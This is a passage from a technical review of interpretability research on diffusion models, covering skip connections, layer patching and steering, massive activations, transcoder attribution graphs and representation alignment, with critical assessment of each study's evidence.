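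Images with similar codes also look similar, but they don't necessarily show the same class of object. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by φ, one group contained athletes and dogs on grass, and another various sea creatures against blue water. Cars clustered more by orientation than by make. Even when the clustering algorithm started from the centres of the labelled classes, it moved towards groups based on the scene's general appearance. The code therefore captures the gist of a picture and only partly matches a definition of semantics based on object class.

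The sampling procedure shows which image properties φ constrains. It doesn't show that the expanding path can generate an image from 512 numbers, because the second operation uses the whole U-Net. The noisy sample still passes through the contracting path, and the features computed there reach the expanding path through the skip connections.

### Why the skip connections matter

In a U-Net, the denoiser's output is G(h, g₁, …, g_n), where h is the bottleneck activation and the g terms are skip features. It would be G(h) if generation worked only from the representation, but the skip features also give the expanding path access to details that the correct velocity depends on.

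*Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) found that long skip connections helped a pixel-denoising transformer that narrows towards the middle, but not one with constant width. Adding them lowered FID from 3.50 to 3.10 in the narrowing transformer and changed it only from 3.59 to 3.63 in the other. They seem to help by carrying fine detail that the narrow layers would discard. *U-REPA* (2025) likewise describes them as compensating for information lost when a U-Net shrinks the image. Without them, the network in *U-Shape Mamba* (2025) still produced plausible animal faces, but the faces were less sharp and FID worsened from 16.87 to 22.84.

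*Let The Pixels Through* (2026) tested another possible explanation, that skip connections help training by giving the error signal a shorter route to early layers. In a transformer with U-Net-style connections, it blocked the error signal through them while still letting features pass forward. The result suggested that the shorter route was unnecessary and that the connections mainly carry information from the input to deeper layers.

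As the noise approaches zero, the denoiser should return its input unchanged, and in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network φ shrinks towards zero. Activations in this network can't be negative, so a small average means that they are close to zero throughout the bottleneck. The image must therefore reach the output mainly through the skip connections.

A weaker version of the proposal remains plausible, in which the bottleneck could supply context that helps the expanding path select which skip features to keep. For example, a pattern of fine lines might be fur or noise, and context indicating a dog in that area would make fur more likely. Kadkhodaie and colleagues similarly describe the expanding blocks as denoising the skip features conditioned on features from below. *Let The Pixels Through* builds a similar mechanism into its network by multiplying skip features by a gate computed from the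 backbone, which substantially improves generation.

This version resembles the fair form of the handover test, in which the generating part receives the noisy latent as well as the representation. In a U-Net, however, most skip features have already been through part of the contracting path. That path supplies both context and detail, so damaging it could spoil both. When *Unified Backbone Refinement* amplified the contracting blocks, the images gained detail but risked losing their original content.

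## Swapping, editing and removing layers to find what each one does

Editing a U-Net's bottleneck can change what the image depicts, and swapping certain skip features can change its layout. Researchers have made similar changes to individual layers throughout a denoiser, including in diffusion transformers. Unlike probes, these experiments can show that a layer influences the image. Establishing what the layer contributes is harder, because changing it also affects the rest of the network.

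### How an intervention works

Researchers patch activations by storing them while the model generates one image, then inserting them at the same layer and denoising step while it generates another. They can do this at a single step or at every step. Starting both runs from the same noise helps, since otherwise the images would also differ in layout.

The result depends on what the researchers overwrite. Let h_k be the residual stream entering block k, f_k the block's computation, and h′_k the stream at the same point in the other image's run.

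| Intervention | Stream after block k | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | h_k + f_k(h_k) | – |
| Skip the block | h_k | Whether the network can manage without this block |
| Replace the block's output | h_k + f_k(h′_k) | What this block adds |
| Replace the whole stream | h′_k + f_k(h′_k) | What information has reached this depth |

Zeroing a block's output is the same as skipping the block, but zeroing the whole stream is much harsher because it erases everything that earlier blocks contributed.

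Skipping a block can make it look less important than it is. Later blocks still receive what the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, so they may make up for the skipped block's contribution. In a made-up example, four blocks build up a feature whose correct value is 8, and each closes half of the remaining gap. The feature rises from 0 to 4, 6, 7 and finally 7.5. Without the second block, it rises to 4, 6 and 7. That block normally adds 2, but removing it lowers the final value by only 0.5. Removing any other block also lowers it by 0.5, even though the first normally adds 4 and the last adds 0.5.

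Replacement is less prone to this problem because it supplies well-formed but wrong information, which later blocks are less likely to correct. Later denoising steps may also undo a change made at a single step, while a change repeated at every step can build up.

Researchers then score the change in the image. CLIP can measure how well the image matches a prompt, DINOv2 can measure how closely it resembles the original, and a vision-language model can answer questions about what it contains. *AttnRouter* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead. It edited images with a 60-block transformer, injecting information from the source image into the attention layers of one 15-layer band at a time. The combined score for following the edit prompt and preserving the source was 0.489 for the first 15 layers, 0.507 for the last 15, and 0.403 for layers 30 to 45. But the first and last bands scored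 well only because the model nearly copied the source. Of the three bands, only layers 30 to 45 improved both parts of the score, and almost all of that gain came from the first seven denoising steps.

### Injecting one image's layers into another

*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) compares layer injection across several models. The experiment generates two images in parallel and, at every denoising step, inserts one image's activations at a single layer into the other's run, repeating this for each layer. In almost all of the models, some layers mainly affected the picture's structure, some its content, and others its surface detail and colours.

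The positions of these layers vary between models. Schaerf reports that content layers come before surface layers in most models, but the only model named with its order is Stable Diffusion 1.4, where surface layers come first.

| Model | Denoiser | Most important layers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | Late contracting path | Surface, then content |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | U-Net | Late contracting path | Not specified |
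| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | Bottleneck and early expanding path | Not specified |
| Kandinsky | U-Net | Expanding path | Not specified |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Transformer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Flux | Transformer | Not specified | Not specified |

The order in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the opposite of what the two-part proposal predicts. But depth is a poor guide to when a U-Net uses a feature, because skip connections let it compute surface features early and use them last.

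The variation among U-Nets is a bigger problem for general claims about layers. If the important layers lie in the contracting path of one model and the expanding path of another, the architecture alone doesn't determine what each part does. The two transformers also have layers with the same three roles, so specialisation doesn't require a contracting and an expanding path. However, the comparison relies on looking at example images, and a layer that mostly changes content may also change some of the surface.

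*Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* uses this specialisation for editing. Injecting two of Stable Diffusion's skip connections, numbered 4 and 5, turned a painted bird into other species while keeping the overall scene.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify the person's gender, so the model determines it from the starting noise. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where this happens. They generated images from such prompts and labeled each one with a separate classifier. They then trained a linear probe for each layer and denoising step to predict the label from the layer's activations, averaged over positions. As with an empty prompt, the probe can't get the label from the text.

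In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were more accurate after self-attention layers, which move information between image positions, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the text. Accuracy peaked around the bottleneck. For most attributes, Zaleska and colleagues selected layers at the bottleneck and in the second expanding stage, where Kim and colleagues' classifier also did best. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the noise contains independent hints in different places, such as a hairstyle in one and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into a consistent person.

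To test whether these layers affect the outcome, they changed the activations to

h′ = h + α s,

where s is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that the probe uses to separate two outcomes, and α sets the strength of the push. They steered two to four self-attention layers, starting only after 15 denoising steps because the probes were unreliable before then.

The aim was to distribute the generated people more evenly across categories. Fairness discrepancy, which measures the distance between the actual and target proportions, fell from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender. For a single prompt with an even target, this is like going from a 90:10 split to 56:44. Image quality barely changed, as FID rose from 120.06 to 122.08. In a separate comparison within the same blocks, steering after self-attention gave a discrepancy of 0.085, compared with 0.365 after cross-attention.

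Zaleska and colleagues also steered 100 images from the prompt "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama in Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 self-attention layers. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the steered and original images.

| Self-attention layers steered | Success | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random layers | 51% | 0.932 |
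| All layers | 91% | 0.779 |

Intervening in the selected layers clearly works well, but this doesn't show that the decision happens only there. Intervening in random layers also had a 51% success rate, though that includes any images that would have shown Obama anyway. If the researchers drew the random layers from all 70, they would include about six of the top 20 on average. The probes also supply the steering directions, so a layer with a more accurate probe may respond better partly because its direction is more accurate.

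The method works in transformers too. Steering ten selected layers in Flux raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering in the opposite direction raised the share of men from 39% to 95%.

Zaleska and colleagues argue that diffusion models use different mechanisms when the noise determines what appears in an image than when the prompt specifies it. They trained probes on eight comparisons, such as whether an image of a man came from a general prompt or from "a photo of a man". The probes were 57% to 89% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because a different prompt can leave traces in the activations even if the same layers determine what appears.

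### Swapping one layer at the first step

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) swapped layer representations between runs of a 40-block video diffusion transformer. The model had to identify a target object on a blank background. They ran it on two configurations of objects, then repeated one run and, at the first denoising step only, replaced the representation at a single layer with the one from the other run.

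Swapping a single layer, anywhere from about layer 15 to layer 35, was enough to make the model switch to the other object. The experiment covered ten pairs, such as cat and bicycle or circle and square, with five random seeds each. In every case, the flip rate was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the end. Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are mainly responsible for semantic decisions.

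This conclusion depends on what the swap replaced. If it replaced only a block's own output, the curve suggests that middle blocks contribute most to the choice. If it replaced the whole residual stream, a swap in the middle would also carry over everything earlier blocks had added. A swap after the last block would then make that step's output identical to the other run's, so the low flip rate there would have to come from later steps undoing the change. In that case, the curve would show how well a change at each depth persists through later steps, not where the model makes the decision.

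A second experiment tested the middle layers without choosing a target. The researchers ran the model with three random seeds and averaged the activations across runs at the first step. Averaging layers 20 to 29 raised the score on a video-reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to 0.716, while averaging layers 0 to 9 gave 0.688 and averaging all 40 gave 0.690. The gain isn't very robust, since the score was only 0.688 with two seeds and fell to 0.675 with six.

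### Removing blocks and withholding the prompt

Li, Yang and colleagues (*TexTailor*, 2026) removed one block at a time from the text-to-image transformers Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux and Qwen Image. They used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relationships, and five fixed seeds. They compared the resulting images with the originals using DINOv2 and CLIP, and had a vision-language model answer questions about the images' contents.

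Removing one of the first six blocks or one of the last blocks did the most damage, while most middle blocks were dispensable. Exceptions included the 18th block in Flux and the 35th in Stable Diffusion 3.5. *QK-Edit* (2026) found similarly large differences between blocks in HunyuanVideo, a video model. Skipping some blocks changed the video greatly, but skipping the 22nd single-stream block made no visible difference. Single-stream blocks process text and image together.

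This is compatible with the layer swaps, in which the middle mattered most, if several middle blocks build up the same semantic content. Removing any one of them could then have little effect, but replacing the stream at that depth would change the content they had built up together. In the four-block example, skipping the second block changes little, but replacing the feature after that block with a wrong value would affect everything that follows.

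Li, Yang and colleagues also zeroed the text activations in one block at a time. This usually did more damage than removing the whole block, especially in about the first 20 blocks. Late blocks mattered less, particularly for the CLIP score. They conclude that earlier blocks render the core semantics and later ones refine the detail.

Part of this pattern may come from how text passes through these networks. In the video model studied in *Zero-Shot Video Deraining with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), only the first block receives the prompt directly, and each later block receives text activations processed by the previous one. Altering the text in an early block therefore affects every later block. If the same applies to the zeroing in *TexTailor*, zeroing in an early block would do more damage even if all blocks used the text equally. Removing a block would do less damage than zeroing because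 the existing text activations would still pass through.

*Zero-Shot Video Deraining with Video Diffusion Models* also withholds the text from one block at a time. It attributes high-frequency detail to blocks 0 to 5 and 15 to 30 because altering them had the least effect on PSNR, a measure of how closely pixels match. Losing fine detail lowers PSNR only slightly, but so does disabling a block that contributes very little.

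Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, avoided zeros by substituting a neutral prompt. To find where the word "Batman" matters, for example, they measured how much it adds to each image position through attention,

c = ‖Σ_h a_h v_h W_h‖,

where a_h is the attention that the position pays to the word in attention head h, v_h is the word's value vector, and W_h converts the result into the form added to the image token. Averaging c over positions, prompts and seeds gives a score for each block. They then generated "the Batman walking through a desert" while giving the highest-scoring blocks the text activations for "a character walking through a desert".

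The number of blocks that needed changing depended on the model and the subject. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In Flux, intervening on a few blocks was more effective at removing celebrities, places and copyrighted characters than at removing animals. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but Van Gogh's style required about 12. So no fixed set of blocks supplies the semantics, even within one category. These experiments locate where information from the prompt enters the image, which may differ from where the network recognises objects in a noisy latent.

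### Massive activations

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, studied channels instead of whole layers. In several diffusion transformers, a few fixed channels, such as channel 810 in Stable Diffusion 3, have much larger values than the rest at every image position. These "massive activations" occur throughout the network, in the channels where adaptive layer normalisation applies the largest scaling to each block's output. Their size barely changed across 1,000 prompts but grew as the noise level fell.

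Gan and colleagues disrupted these channels in a single layer and let the remaining blocks run normally. The pictures lost fine detail in textures, eyes and hair, but kept the same objects, colours and layout. The damaged image matched the prompt better than the undamaged one in 51.2% of comparisons scored with CLIP and 46.2% of those scored with another image-text model. Disrupting the same number of other channels, chosen at random, had a negligible effect.

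This is the clearest evidence of damage to detail that largely spares semantics. However, the random channels are a weak control because their values are much smaller, so disrupting them changes the residual stream less. A better control would spread an equally large change over many ordinary channels.

The researchers also used the damaged predictions to improve images. At each step, they calculated the difference between the normal prediction and one made with the massive activations suppressed, then amplified it, much as classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of the prompt. For class-conditional DiT-XL, this lowered FID from 9.52 to 5.77. In Stable Diffusion 3 without classifier-free guidance, it raised an aesthetic score from 5.58 to 6.01 and one measure of agreement with the prompt from 66.74 to 76.52.

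The improvement in prompt agreement does not fit well with the claim that these channels affect only detail. Perhaps the scoring model recognises well-drawn objects more easily, or perhaps suppressing the channels also removes some semantic information. When the researchers added classifier-free guidance, the method still improved the aesthetic score but slightly lowered prompt agreement, which fits the claim better.

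The same channels make the network's features less useful for recognising what is in an image. Many methods compare two positions by the angle between their activation vectors. Suppose two positions both have a value of 100 in one massive channel, while their other channels form vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, so the positions look almost identical. If we reduce the massive channel to 1 in both positions, the similarity falls to 1/101, or 0.01.

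Gan and colleagues used the model's own normalisation to reduce the dominance of these massive channels, then added back a rescaled map of their values. Accuracy at matching corresponding points on different objects rose from 29.9% to 64.7%. The overlap score for semantic segmentation rose from 48.8 to 54.9, and depth-estimation error fell from 0.256 to 0.220. The normalisation also rescales the other channels, so the massive ones may not account for the whole gain.

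These results support Meng and colleagues' argument that a strong signal needed for the output can hide semantic information without erasing it. They also suggest a different kind of division from the one proposed. Channels important for detail and those that distinguish objects could pass side by side through the same blocks.

### Damage to semantics and damage to detail

The selective-damage test requires one intervention that damages only the semantics and another that damages only the detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, come closest to showing both in one model. They added random noise to the output of one block at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose medium-sized version has 24 blocks. Noise in early blocks made the image unrecognisable. Noise in middle blocks disrupted the main subject, such as Taylor Swift's face or a swirling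 starry sky, and noise in late blocks changed only small details.

This could be a difference in severity. Noise added early passes through many more blocks than noise added near the output, and those blocks can amplify it. If detail is easier to disturb than the subject, weak damage would affect only detail and stronger damage would affect both, even in a network with no specialised parts. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that the images with the wrong subject still had good texture, but they judged the images by eye and didn't score detail separately.

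Their steering experiment is better evidence that semantics can change without spoiling the image. They subtracted a middle block's text activations for an unwanted concept from those for a safe one, then added the difference to early and middle blocks. This cut a celebrity-recognition score from 0.602 to 0.020, while the aesthetic score fell only from 5.621 to 5.522. But the difference came from text activations, so the experiment may have changed the instructions without affecting how the network reads the noisy latent. The gender steering by Zaleska and colleagues avoids this problem because the prompt didn't specify gender, and it also had little effect on image quality.

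There is evidence that some interventions selectively change semantics and others selectively change detail, but none of these studies shows both effects in the same network with separate scores for each. The contrast may also partly reflect the method, because steering moves activations towards another valid outcome, whereas disrupting massive activations damages them. Flux would be a convenient model for testing this, because researchers have already steered gender in it and found massive activations there. The test would apply both interventions at matched strengths and score every image for both semantics and detail. Even if it found both effects, that wouldn't necessarily support a division between early and late layers, because massive activations occur throughout the network.

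## Tracing connections between learned features

Editing or removing a layer changes everything it computes. Researchers can instead break activations down into learned features, such as one for red regions and another for cat eyes, and look for connections between them. This is closer to the definition of a circuit as components joined by edges. If a denoiser has separate reading and generating parts, the connections might also show the boundary between them.

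### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In *Revelio*, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a few features. The features show what is present at one point in the network, but not how the next layer uses it. Suppose one autoencoder describes an MLP's input and another describes its output. Each neuron in the MLP applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of many input features, so the effect of one feature on the output depends on all the others. Derivatives can estimate this effect, but only for a specific input and small changes.

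A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input x:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i z_i d_i + b, with z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i).

The encoder vector e_i determines which inputs activate feature i, and the decoder vector d_i, scaled by the activation, is what the feature adds to the output. For example, if feature i has activation 3, it adds 3d_i to the residual stream. If a later feature's encoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with d_i, feature i contributes 1.5 to the later feature's preactivation, the value before ReLU. If everything else contributes −2, the preactivation is −0.5. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the later feature stays off. In a real network, attention and normalisation between the two features complicate this calculation.

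### Building a graph for one feature

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply this method to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image transformer that generates an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks are double-stream, meaning that image and text tokens have separate weights and exchange information only through a shared attention layer. The next 38 are single-stream. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. A penalty on the activations kept most features at zero. In tests on three blocks, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate.

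The inputs to an MLP change a lot as the noise level falls, so each transcoder uses t to compute a scale and a shift for every channel of its input. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers, does much the same. Without this adjustment, the image transcoders barely changed, but the text transcoder in one block had about twice the error, and the one in another block needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features.

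To trace a feature, Mazur and colleagues first run the model on one prompt and store its activations at one denoising step. They then freeze the attention weights and the denominators used in normalisation. They replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the stored error, so the output stays the same. If the set of active features also stays fixed, every remaining connection is linear. The contribution of a source feature to the target's preactivation is

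A = z · (g ⊙ gate) · d,

where z is the source's activation and d is its decoder vector. The gate is the factor by which the block scales each channel of its MLP output, and g is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to the residual stream just after the source's block. Because attention connects the streams, a text feature can contribute to an image feature. The contributions of all features, transcoder errors and input embeddings add up exactly to the target's preactivation, minus a constant.

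The graph is then built backwards from the target:

1. A backward pass gives the contribution of every earlier feature, error and input, and the algorithm keeps those above a small threshold.
2. The algorithm selects the 50 features with the most influence on the target and traces their sources in the same way. It repeats this up to a limit of 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes per graph.
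3. It combines the contributions of features it has not traced into error terms, and merges copies of the same feature at different positions.
4. It removes weak features and connections, keeping the features and inputs that account for 80% of the influence within each stream.

For image features, this reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to 310. On average, features explain 46% of the target quantity in these graphs, error terms explain 30%, and inputs explain 12%. Thresholds and pruning remove the rest. Graphs for text features are more complete, with features explaining 84%.

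Mazur and colleagues also removed single features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences in the graphs. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features, so the graphs capture much of the real influence but far from all of it.

The assumption that the same features stay active may introduce error. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption in language models. With autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change. With ReLU, which DifFRACT uses, features switching on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change.

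### Changing features and looking at the pictures

Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs by multiplying chosen activations by a factor during generation. In ten experiments, annotators compared the original and altered images without knowing which intervention had produced the change. The table shows some of the results.

| Intervention | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress text features for "cat" in the first two steps | Cat disappears in 72.2% of images | 0% in the last two steps |
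| Suppress features for the context of a baseball bat | Shape remains but identity is lost in 87.5% | 27.1% when suppressing features for the bat itself |
| Suppress dog features and invert a feature that inhibits cat features | Dog becomes a cat in 36.1% | 2.8% with dog features alone, 0% with the inhibiting feature alone |
| Amplify "right" and suppress "left" | Red object moves to the right in 85% | 39% when only suppressing "left" |
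| Amplify features for emptiness in prompts such as "a room without a cat" | Cat is absent in 12.5% | 8.75% without intervention |

The context features in the second row respond to words such as "batter" and "glove" but not to "baseball bat", so a search for features active on "baseball bat" would miss them. Suppressing them usually left a plain wooden stick, although a vision-language model that relabelled the images found one in only 37.5%, because it still labelled many of the sticks as bats. Suppressing the features for the bat itself replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. In the dog experiment, the combined intervention used different strengths from the separate ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the inhibiting feature.

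The most careful comparison used prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which the model tends to draw the usual red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed an image feature for red together with three text features, and varied only how they chose the text features. Features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images and destroyed the object in 13.8%. Features that tended to be active at the same time as the red one produced the requested colour in 76.7% and destroyed the object in 21.7%. The difference in colour was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in destroyed objects as judged by the vision-language model. Tracing connections therefore added little over co-activation in this diffusion model.

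It helped more in two other models, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For both, the vision-language model judged all the images, and the figures cover only cases where the unaltered model had generated the object in red.

| Model | Requested colour, graph | Requested colour, co-activation | Object destroyed, graph | Object destroyed, co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[dev] | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
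| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

These experiments show that changing semantic features can change the picture, often in the way the graph predicts. They are weaker evidence of how much the features matter in ordinary generation, because the interventions are extreme. The colour experiments multiply activations by −80, so an activation of 2 becomes −160, even though ReLU never produces negative values. The examples are also not a random sample. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and pursued those that suggested a testable explanation, whether or not the test later succeeded.

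### Connected features and separate modules

DifFRACT doesn't test whether the denoiser has separate modules for semantic representation and generation. Each graph explains one feature at one denoising step, so it leaves out features that don't influence that target. In FLUX, the graphs also cover only the first 16 of 57 blocks, so they can't show any generation module in the 38 single-stream blocks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium would be a better model for this test, because 16 blocks make up two thirds of its network.

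The features do change with depth. Mazur and colleagues examined selected features from three of FLUX's double-stream blocks:

| Block | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Edges, lines and areas of colour | Particular words and phrases |
| 12 | Bicycles, cat eyes, hands, reflections and shadows | Names and quantities |
| 18 | Supporting surfaces, outlines and types of scene | Mostly the end-of-text token |

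We would expect a part that reads an image to progress from edges to objects, and this progression occurs within the first third of the network. But the researchers chose which features to visualise by how sharply and how often they activated, so the table describes some features but doesn't measure how much semantic content each block holds.

The transcoders may also miss much of the computation that generates detail. When they replaced all 32 MLPs without error correction, the images kept roughly the same composition and objects but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

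A direct test could start from the denoiser's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly includes the scores for possible output words as nodes in its graphs of models that produce text. For a denoiser, one graph could trace a change in the object and another a change in its texture. Two modules would appear as two groups of features with many connections within each group and few between them. Suppressing each group separately would then be the selective-damage test.

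### From the prompt to the noisy image

The graphs show a clearer division between denoising steps. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at four noise levels in each model and measured how the total influence was split between the image and text streams.

| Noise level t | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| About 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
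| About 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| About 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

At t = 1, the prompt is the only source of information about the subject. As denoising continues, the subject appears in the latent, and the image features depend more on the image stream. This shift is slower in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where 17.2% of the influence still comes directly from the text embeddings at t = 0.25, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

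The prompt can still matter when the image share is high, because earlier steps have already put its content into the latent. But the high share suggests that a prompted model gets little information from the latent at first and much more later. Braunstein and colleagues' view that the text encoder supplies the semantics therefore fits the first step better than the later ones. The cat experiment also supports this account, because suppressing the text features had no effect once the latent showed a cat.

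### When layout and style can be changed

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied the same process in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for three noise levels and three blocks (the bottleneck and the nearest attention block on either side). They labelled each feature with the objects that most often appeared where it was active, then used the features to predict where each object named in a prompt would appear in the final image.

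Even at the first step, when the model's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable, the predicted and final regions had an overlap score of about 0.26 at the bottleneck. Accuracy rose until about t = 0.5 and then levelled off. All three blocks contained information about layout, and Tinaz and colleagues found no strong specialisation among them.

They then changed features at the bottleneck. For layout, they tried to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. For style, they added features such as one for a cartoon look, and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to that concept rose at all.

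| Stage of denoising | Layout success | Style success | Average rise in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, t from 1 to 0.6 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle, t from 0.6 to 0.2 | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Final, t from 0.2 to 0 | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

Style edits at the early stage mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and edits at the final stage changed only small textures. Success rates for style look high at every stage because even a tiny rise in similarity counts as a success, so the average rise is more informative.

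Layout edits succeeded less at later stages, but the comparison isn't fully controlled because Tinaz and colleagues used an intervention strength of 4,000 at the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Still, the middle-stage edits already distorted the image without moving the object, so greater strength might not have helped.

Changes to the same layer therefore affected layout at high noise and style at intermediate noise. The layer may change function with t, or it may always carry both kinds of information while the latent gradually fixes the layout. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Skip connections bypass the bottleneck, which may be why the early layout edits had to be so strong.

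Because Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each noise level, they couldn't directly follow one feature through denoising. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) instead trained one autoencoder on activations from six steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first subtracted the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from the previous recorded step, leaving mainly what was new. With this subtraction, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their activity at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% without it.

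The method is designed to separate features by time, so this contrast doesn't show that the denoiser itself has separate stages. But the timing is informative. When Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, the five features that changed most identified the correct step in 60% of cases, compared with 25% by guessing. A related test with class labels also worked in DiT-XL. The study doesn't establish what the features mean or whether they cause the changes in the picture.

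### Attention entropy and ablation scores

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, Roy (2025) reports eight specialised types of attention and concludes that real faces require more complex circuits than synthetic ones. The experiments used 2,000 images from each group and a U-Net with 262 million parameters and eight attention heads.

Roy measured specialisation with entropy, which is higher the more widely a head spreads its attention. Entropy doesn't show what the head detects. A head that attends equally to eight positions has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether they contain an edge, fur or part of a face. Roy's table gives nearly equal entropies for the heads labelled edge detection and texture analysis, 3.18 and 3.09, while the abstract gives 4.16 for texture. The table lists only four of the eight heads, with importance scores from 0.0000055 to 0.0011. If these are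 relative increases in error, like Roy's scores for whole layers, disrupting even the most important head raises the error by only about 0.1%.

The complexity ratio of 1.084 applies only at step 100 of 1,000, where the image has little noise. At steps 600 and 900, the ratios are 0.966 and 0.979, so the synthetic faces have the higher complexity. Roy defines the complexity of a layer's features as the product of their standard deviation, range and sparsity, but gives no formula for the "circuit complexity" used in the ratio. If circuit complexity depends on scale in the same way, activations about 4% larger would produce a ratio of 1.084 without any difference in circuits.

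Roy also removed groups of layers and measured the increase in mean squared error. On synthetic faces at step 300, removing the middle layers raised the error by 154%, compared with 122% for the late expanding layers and 24% for the early contracting layers. These groups matter to denoising, but a single error score can't show whether the damage is to semantics or detail. Roy doesn't trace connections between heads or test whether any subset of heads is enough to carry out a function, so the entropy and ablation scores don't identify circuits in the sense used here.

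## Training chosen layers to match a pretrained image encoder

Experiments on trained diffusion models have not found a clean boundary between semantic representation and generation. *Efficient Generative Model Training via Embedded Representation Warmup*, by Liu and colleagues, draws its main evidence for such a boundary from training chosen blocks to match a pretrained image encoder. The method extends Yu and colleagues' representation alignment (REPA). Alignment clearly speeds up training, but what this implies about models trained without it depends on why it works.

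### The alignment loss

During training, the denoiser receives a noisy latent, while a frozen encoder, usually DINOv2, receives the clean image. For each patch n, the encoder outputs a feature vector y_n. A small MLP called the projection head takes the denoiser's token for the same patch after a chosen block, h_n, and converts it into a vector of the same length as y_n. The alignment loss is

L_align = −(1/N) Σ_n sim(y_n, P(h_n)),

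where N is the number of patches, P is the projection head and sim is usually cosine similarity. The total loss is L_velocity + λ L_align. Results hardly depend on the weight λ, with an FID of 7.9 at λ = 0.5 and 7.8 at λ = 1. The sampler uses neither the encoder nor the projection head.

The alignment loss trains only the projection head and the blocks up to the chosen one, while the velocity loss trains every block. Because the projection head can ignore some directions in the residual stream, a block can match DINOv2 closely and still pass on the noisy latent in those directions. Alignment therefore adds semantic features without forcing the early blocks to discard detail.

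Without guidance, SiT-XL with alignment at block 8 reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, while the ordinary model reached 8.3 after seven million. The aligned model improved to 5.9 after four million steps.

### Which block to align

Yu and colleagues aligned a different block in each version of SiT-L, which has 24 blocks, and trained every version for 400,000 steps. They measured probe accuracy at the aligned block.

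| Aligned block | FID | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – |
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 14 | 11.6 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1% |

FID is best at block 8, although probe accuracy keeps rising up to block 16. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that aligning only the early blocks gives the later ones a strong representation to build on, so they can mainly model high-frequency detail.

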